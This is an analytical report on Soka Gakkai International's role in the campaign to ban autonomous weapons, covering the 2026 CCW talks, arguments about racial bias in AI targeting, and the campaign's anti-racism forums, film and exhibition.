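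SGI's question is a stronger objection to the assumption that only careful armies will have these weapons. A state may trust its own testing and commanders, but it cannot control an opponent's. SGI also shares the coalition founders' worry that autonomous weapons would make governments readier to use force. If a weapon halved the civilian deaths in each attack but led to three times as many attacks, total civilian deaths would rise by half. These figures are illustrative, and SGI offers no evidence of how large either effect would be.

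Precision can also mean either hitting the point aimed at or choosing the right person, and a weapon may do the first without the second. Users of autonomous weapons "likely will not know who or what will be struck", or when and where, according to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). This is also the best reply to the claim that existing law is enough, because commanders must weigh the likely harm to civilians before an attack, which is difficult without knowing where or when it will happen. SGI relies more on the ICRC's warning that armed forces already violate the laws of war routinely and deliberately. That is weaker support for a treaty, because states that ignore the present rules might ignore new ones.

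SGI objects to letting a machine treat a person as data and decide to kill. If that is wrong, it is wrong even when the machine chooses correctly, so the objection doesn't ultimately depend on error rates. But anyone who holds this view must accept that a ban could sometimes lead to civilian deaths, and SGI does not address that possibility.

### The talks in 2026

SGI published its July statement when support for negotiations was growing. Seventy states had backed negotiations by the GGE's March session, where support was also growing for requiring "context-appropriate human judgment and control". SGI hoped that the group's final session, from 31 August to 4 September, would recommend negotiating a treaty with a ban on antipersonnel weapons.

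The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. It agreed on elements for an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to a United Nations transcript, so it left open whether the instrument would be binding. In August the ICRC had called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiating a treaty. Magnus Løvold (2026) writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that states then weakened the text before adopting it. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so his account comes from one side of the dispute.

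The review conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed launching negotiations. Løvold reports that a clear majority initially supported a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and that about a dozen states were willing to try for a one-year deadline. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). That number is not directly comparable with the 70 states in March, which had supported a particular joint statement.

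Because the CCW works by consensus, the majority had to keep making concessions. In Løvold's account, the proposed "protocol" had become an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements by the early hours of Saturday. At about 2 a.m. the text still included "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3:30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone.

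The conference agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The rules that states propose in those two years could be legally binding or optional, according to NPR's *Killer robots* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement", though she accepted that people could view it pessimistically. Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate", and activists blamed Russia and the United States.

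SGI had asked for a commitment to negotiate a treaty that would ban weapons that target people, but it got neither the commitment nor the ban. States can still propose such a ban in the new talks, but any one of them can block it. Løvold concludes that governments serious about binding rules will now have to pursue them outside the CCW.

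## What has SGI contributed on racism and public education, and how does the coalition describe it?

SGI's religious statements present autonomous weapons as a danger to everyone's humanity. Hayley Ramsay-Jones, director of its Geneva office, has argued that these weapons would endanger some people much more than others. This argument about racism is probably SGI's most distinctive contribution to the coalition. SGI and the coalition also ran a year-long programme on racism within disarmament organisations, and SGI has helped with a film, a video series and an exhibition. The coalition credited SGI for some of this work in its 2020 report, but did not name SGI in its 2018 and 2025 reports.

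### Ramsay-Jones's argument about bias

In "Intersectionality and Racism", an essay that Stop Killer Robots published in or after 2019, Ramsay-Jones argues that AI is not neutral, because racism can enter a system at every stage from its design to its regulation. She adds that if armed forces or police then put that system in a weapon, its mistakes would mostly affect people who already suffer discrimination.

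She says part of the problem is that mostly white men develop the technology in the West, so it works best for them. She cites research by Joy Buolamwini of MIT, who found error rates of over 19% for darker-skinned people and 34.4% for dark-skinned women. But Buolamwini tested how well commercial software classified people's gender, so her results do not show how often a system would mistake one person for another, which matters more for a weapon.

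Achiume (2020) gives better evidence on that point in *Racial discrimination and emerging digital technologies*, her report as the UN's Special Rapporteur on racism. She cites a 2019 review of 189 facial recognition algorithms from 99 developers, which found that many were 10 to 100 times more likely to misidentify a black or East Asian face than a white one. AI has changed a great deal since 2019, so the review shows that error rates can differ greatly by race, but not how much they differ today.

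Ramsay-Jones also blames the data. Police who patrol one neighbourhood heavily will record more crime there than in a similar one they rarely visit. Software trained on those records then marks the first neighbourhood as dangerous, so police patrol it even more, make more arrests and add them to the records. Achiume describes this cycle in Los Angeles, where police used ten years of crime data to predict where crimes would happen in the next 12 hours. The department later suspended use of the software.

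The essay gives examples from gang databases. In New York, 99% of the people in the police database were people of colour. In California, state auditors found 42 babies under the age of one in a gang database, including 28 who had "admitted" to being members. Babies cannot admit to anything, so some of these records were false, and software trained on them would treat them as fact.

In London, 78% of the people in the police's Gangs Matrix were black, while Ramsay-Jones says police figures showed that black people were responsible for 27% of violent offences. Achiume applies the 27% figure to serious youth violence, a narrower category.

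Ramsay-Jones thinks automation would make such bias worse by spreading it. A few racist police officers can harm a limited number of people, but a whole force may use the same biased software. Victims' families would also find it harder to get justice. Courts in many countries already struggle to hold police and soldiers responsible for unlawfully killing people of colour. If an autonomous weapon did the killing, courts would also have to decide who was responsible for it, and perhaps nobody could explain why the system selected its target.

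She places this in a longer history in which people of colour have been harmed by science and received few of its benefits. Her example is James Marion Sims, a nineteenth-century American doctor who developed gynaecological treatments through painful experiments on enslaved black women. She regards weapons that kill on the basis of data as a continuation of colonial violence.

### From courts to weapons

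One of the essay's main pieces of evidence is a 2016 study by the news organisation ProPublica of software used in the criminal courts to predict whether offenders will commit another crime. The study used the scores of 7,000 people over two years. According to Ramsay-Jones, the software gave African Americans a 45% higher risk score than white offenders of the same age, gender and criminal record.

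This figure compares scores, not mistakes. People can also count the mistakes in more than one way, and disputes about such software are often about which way is right. Suppose that police later rearrest 50 out of 100 people in one group and 20 out of 100 in another. The software labels 60 people in the first group and 20 in the second as high-risk, and police rearrest 60% of the labelled people in each group. A high-risk label is therefore equally reliable for both groups. But among the people police do not rearrest, the software has wrongly labelled 24 out of 50 in the first group (48%) and only 8 out of 80 in the second (10%). The software's makers could correctly cite the equal reliability as evidence that it is fair, while its critics could correctly cite the unequal rates of wrongful labelling as evidence that it is unfair.

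Comparing people with the same criminal record does not remove the problem either, because the record partly depends on where police patrol. Achiume quotes a study which found that the data used by American risk assessment tools predicted disadvantage and police presence better than a person's behaviour.

It is unclear how much of this applies to weapons. Court software uses records to predict what someone might do over months or years, and a judge can question the result. An autonomous weapon uses sensors to recognise a target that is present, and attacks without human approval. The evidence from courts supports the general claim that biased data leads to biased results, but it can't be used to estimate how often a weapon would attack the wrong person.

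Facial recognition is a closer comparison. Ramsay-Jones writes that a London police system misidentified more than 98% of the people at a carnival of Caribbean music and culture. The figure more likely means that 98% of the system's matches were wrong, not that it misidentified nearly everyone who attended. Even fairly accurate software can produce mostly wrong matches when police are looking for very few people. For example, if police are looking for 10 people in a crowd of 10,000, and the system finds all 10 but also wrongly matches 1% of the others, then about 100 of its 110 matches are wrong.

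A weapon that searched for a few fighters among many civilians would have the same difficulty. If its error rate were twice as high for one ethnic group, a civilian from that group would be twice as likely to be attacked by mistake. Police officers can at least check a match before they arrest someone.

The argument applies less well to weapons that target radar stations or tanks, because they do not classify people. In wars where everyone in the area belongs to the same ethnic group, the danger would instead be that software developed elsewhere misread local clothes or behaviour and mistook civilians for fighters. The evidence is most relevant to policing, where Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) also expects governments to use autonomous weapons. Researchers have studied bias in AI extensively but bias in these weapons much less, so the argument still relies mostly on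 analogy.

A sceptic could also reply that humans are biased. Chatham House's *A History of Racial Bias in the Use of Lethal Force* cites the UN committee on racial discrimination, which attributed racist killings by police to systemic discrimination rather than a few bad officers. It might be easier to test and correct one piece of software than to change the attitudes of thousands of officers. Ramsay-Jones's points about scale and secrecy partly answer this, because a fault would affect every copy of the software and its makers might not understand it. But she does not show that autonomous weapons would be more biased than the people they replaced.

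Bias alone does not justify a permanent ban. Achiume says that discrimination will not be "cured" by better modelling, because its causes are political and social. Even so, she suggests that governments may need to ban some technologies only until they have sufficiently reduced the risk of harm. If a weapon were equally accurate for every group, the complaint about unequal errors would no longer apply, and SGI would have to rely on its objection to machines killing people at all.

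### The submission to the UN

On 29 January 2020 Ramsay-Jones submitted her argument, under the title "Racism and Fully Autonomous Weapons", to Achiume, the UN Special Rapporteur on racism, who was preparing the report on digital technologies. Achiume published the report in June 2020 and acknowledged the submissions she had received, but she does not appear to have cited Ramsay-Jones or discussed autonomous weapons. Both women wrote about the London gangs database and software for predicting reoffending, but this is weak evidence of influence because both subjects were already well known and Achiume cited other sources for them.

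*The risks of autonomous weapons* (2022), an article in the International Review of the Red Cross, cites the submission in a footnote alongside a feminist critique of these weapons and a working paper by six states. The article extends the argument about bias to people with disabilities. It argues that bias in AI, the military and the police puts them at risk, and that states have left them out of the discussions. The coalition helped fund the article, so the citation is not an independent endorsement of Ramsay-Jones's work.

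### Racism within the coalition

Ramsay-Jones ended her essay by asking campaigners to examine their own organisations, including whose voices were missing and who misused power. The coalition began to do this in May 2020, when it set up a Working Group on Intersectionality. According to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2020*, the group consisted of campaigners with experience in diversity, equality and inclusion, who recommended ways to make the coalition's structures and working practices more inclusive. The report does not list the members, but in 2022 SGI described Ramsay-Jones as the group's representative. It is unclear whether she helped to found the group or what changes it achieved.

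In June 2020, during the Black Lives Matter protests, the coalition published a statement of solidarity. It admitted that it and other civil society groups had "failed to address systemic racism" in their own structures, and promised action. Ramsay-Jones had been linking racism to autonomous weapons since at least January, so SGI's work on the issue began before the protests.

SGI and the coalition then devoted the Humanitarian Disarmament Forum to race and intersectionality. The forum brings together people who work to limit weapons because of the human harm they cause. It took place online for the first time, from 19 to 21 October 2020, and drew 115 participants from 40 countries, a record for the event. Ramsay-Jones and Mary Wareham, the coalition's coordinator, opened it. Dominique Day, who chaired the UN's working group on people of African descent, gave the main speech and asked participants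 to consider how they might be sustaining racism.

Most of the forum was about the participants' own behaviour. Two anti-racism educators, Judy Blair and Reagan Price, led three sessions in which people discussed their experiences of power, privilege and oppression. Participants then began a year of study in local groups. From January 2021 they could also attend a monthly book club on subjects including racism in science, caste and white privilege.

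Before the year ended, Ramsay-Jones and three colleagues helped Bogani (2021), a member of the coalition's staff, draft a statement on race and disarmament for the UN General Assembly. They called the lack of a deliberate anti-racist approach to disarmament "a monumental oversight". The statement brought the forum's themes to governments, though it may not have resulted directly from the forum.

About 65 people attended the closing session on 3 November 2021, according to Soka Gakkai International's *2021 Humanitarian Disarmament Forum on “Race and Intersectionality”* (2021). Ramsay-Jones again gave the opening remarks. The panel included Lydia X. Z. Brown, a lawyer who works on disability, and Maher Akremi from a network for women of colour in peace and security. Participants discussed how real support for colleagues differs from tokenism in one workshop, and how to change their organisations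 in another.

Attendance was little more than half what it had been a year earlier. Some decline is normal in a long voluntary course, and one day in November may not have suited everyone. A better test would be whether the organisations hired different people, changed who spoke for them or gave more power to members in poorer countries. SGI says that participants assessed what they had changed, but does not give their answers.

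### The film, the videos and the exhibition

*Immoral Code*, a 23-minute documentary produced by Stop Killer Robots, contrasts the complexity of human decisions with a machine's binary logic. It raises the question of whether it could ever be acceptable to let a machine decide who lives or dies. Viewers are then invited to sign a petition for a new treaty. Ramsay-Jones advised the filmmakers on representation, race and gender, according to Soka Gakkai International's *SGI Supports Launch Of “Immoral Code” Film Calling for New International Law* (2022).

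The coalition first showed the film at a cinema in London on 19 May 2022 and released it online five days later. SGI and five other organisations, including Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, supported the launch. SGI does not say whether its support included money, and there are no clear figures for the film's cost or audience.

Soka Gakkai's peace committee showed the film in Japan in October 2022 as part of a series on the UN's development goals. In May 2025, Stop Killer Robots screened it in New York for campaigners and diplomats, shortly before the General Assembly's consultations on autonomous weapons. In *SGI Issues Statement Calling for Early Regulation of Autonomous Weapons* (2026), SGI promised to keep promoting the film.

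In December 2022 the coalition released six short videos, hosted by an SGI representative, about the harm of digital dehumanisation and how to resist it. SGI showed some of this material in March 2023 at an event on women and technology it held during the annual session of the UN's Commission on the Status of Women. This was a useful audience because many people there worked on gender equality and might never have attended a meeting about weapons.

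The exhibition "Automated by Design" also presents autonomous weapons as one example of a wider problem with automated decisions. Identity 2.0, a creative studio that works on technology and digital rights, curated and produced the exhibition for the coalition. Soka Gakkai International's *Report on Disarmament Education Activities* says that SGI and Amnesty International supported the work, again without saying how much either paid.

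More than 60 people, including diplomats and UN officials, attended the exhibition's opening near UN headquarters on 13 October 2023. The exhibition then went to the Austrian government's conference in Vienna in April 2024, though the number of delegates who saw it there is unknown. There is also an online version.

SGI's work on autonomous weapons has so far reached small audiences compared with its work on nuclear weapons. Its exhibition on nuclear abolition had visited over 90 cities in 21 countries by May 2024. That March, its youth members in Japan helped organise a festival on nuclear disarmament and climate change, which drew about 70,000 people to the national stadium in Tokyo and over 500,000 viewers online. Its autonomous weapons exhibition may have been more useful for persuading diplomats than for educating the public, since both of its main showings were beside diplomatic meetings.

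### How the coalition describes SGI

The coalition has said little about SGI in its annual reports. Its report on 2018 did not mention SGI and misspelt Ramsay-Jones's surname in the caption to her photograph. SGI was a new member at the time, so there may not have been much to report.

SGI is much more prominent in the 2020 report, which covers the year to March 2021. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots listed the forum among the year's highlights, named SGI as its co-host, and named SGI as a partner in the interfaith statement of February 2021. The report is the coalition's clearest recognition of SGI's work, and it supports SGI's own account of the forum.

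In a first-person profile on the coalition's website, Ramsay-Jones describes SGI's disarmament work as "race-sensitive" and "intersectional". In Stop Killer Robots' *Real Stories*, she says that SGI draws attention to the unequal effects of weapons and to how campaigning organisations can themselves be oppressive. The coalition published this description, but it is not the coalition's own assessment of SGI.

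In the profile, she also writes about why the subject matters to her personally. As a dark-skinned person, she wonders whether an automated soap dispenser or facial recognition system will detect her. She worries that a health care algorithm could deny treatment to black or poor people without their knowledge. She believes the underlying problem is the tendency to regard some groups as less worthy than others. This is close to SGI's older argument about the attitude behind nuclear weapons.

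Stop Killer Robots does not mention SGI in its 2025 report. The section on religious leaders is about a letter to Pope Leo XIV, and the account of the *Immoral Code* screening does not say who helped with the film. SGI says it was active that year. But the report names only a few of the coalition's members, so the omission does not show that the coalition thought SGI's work unimportant.

Some ideas SGI promoted are still in the report. In November 2020, a month after the first part of the forum, the coalition adopted the goal of challenging "inequalities and oppressions" that technology reproduces or makes worse. It repeated the goal in almost identical words in 2025. Ramsay-Jones may have influenced the wording through the forum or the working group, but other members were also writing about racism, gender and disability. The coalition does not say who proposed the wording.
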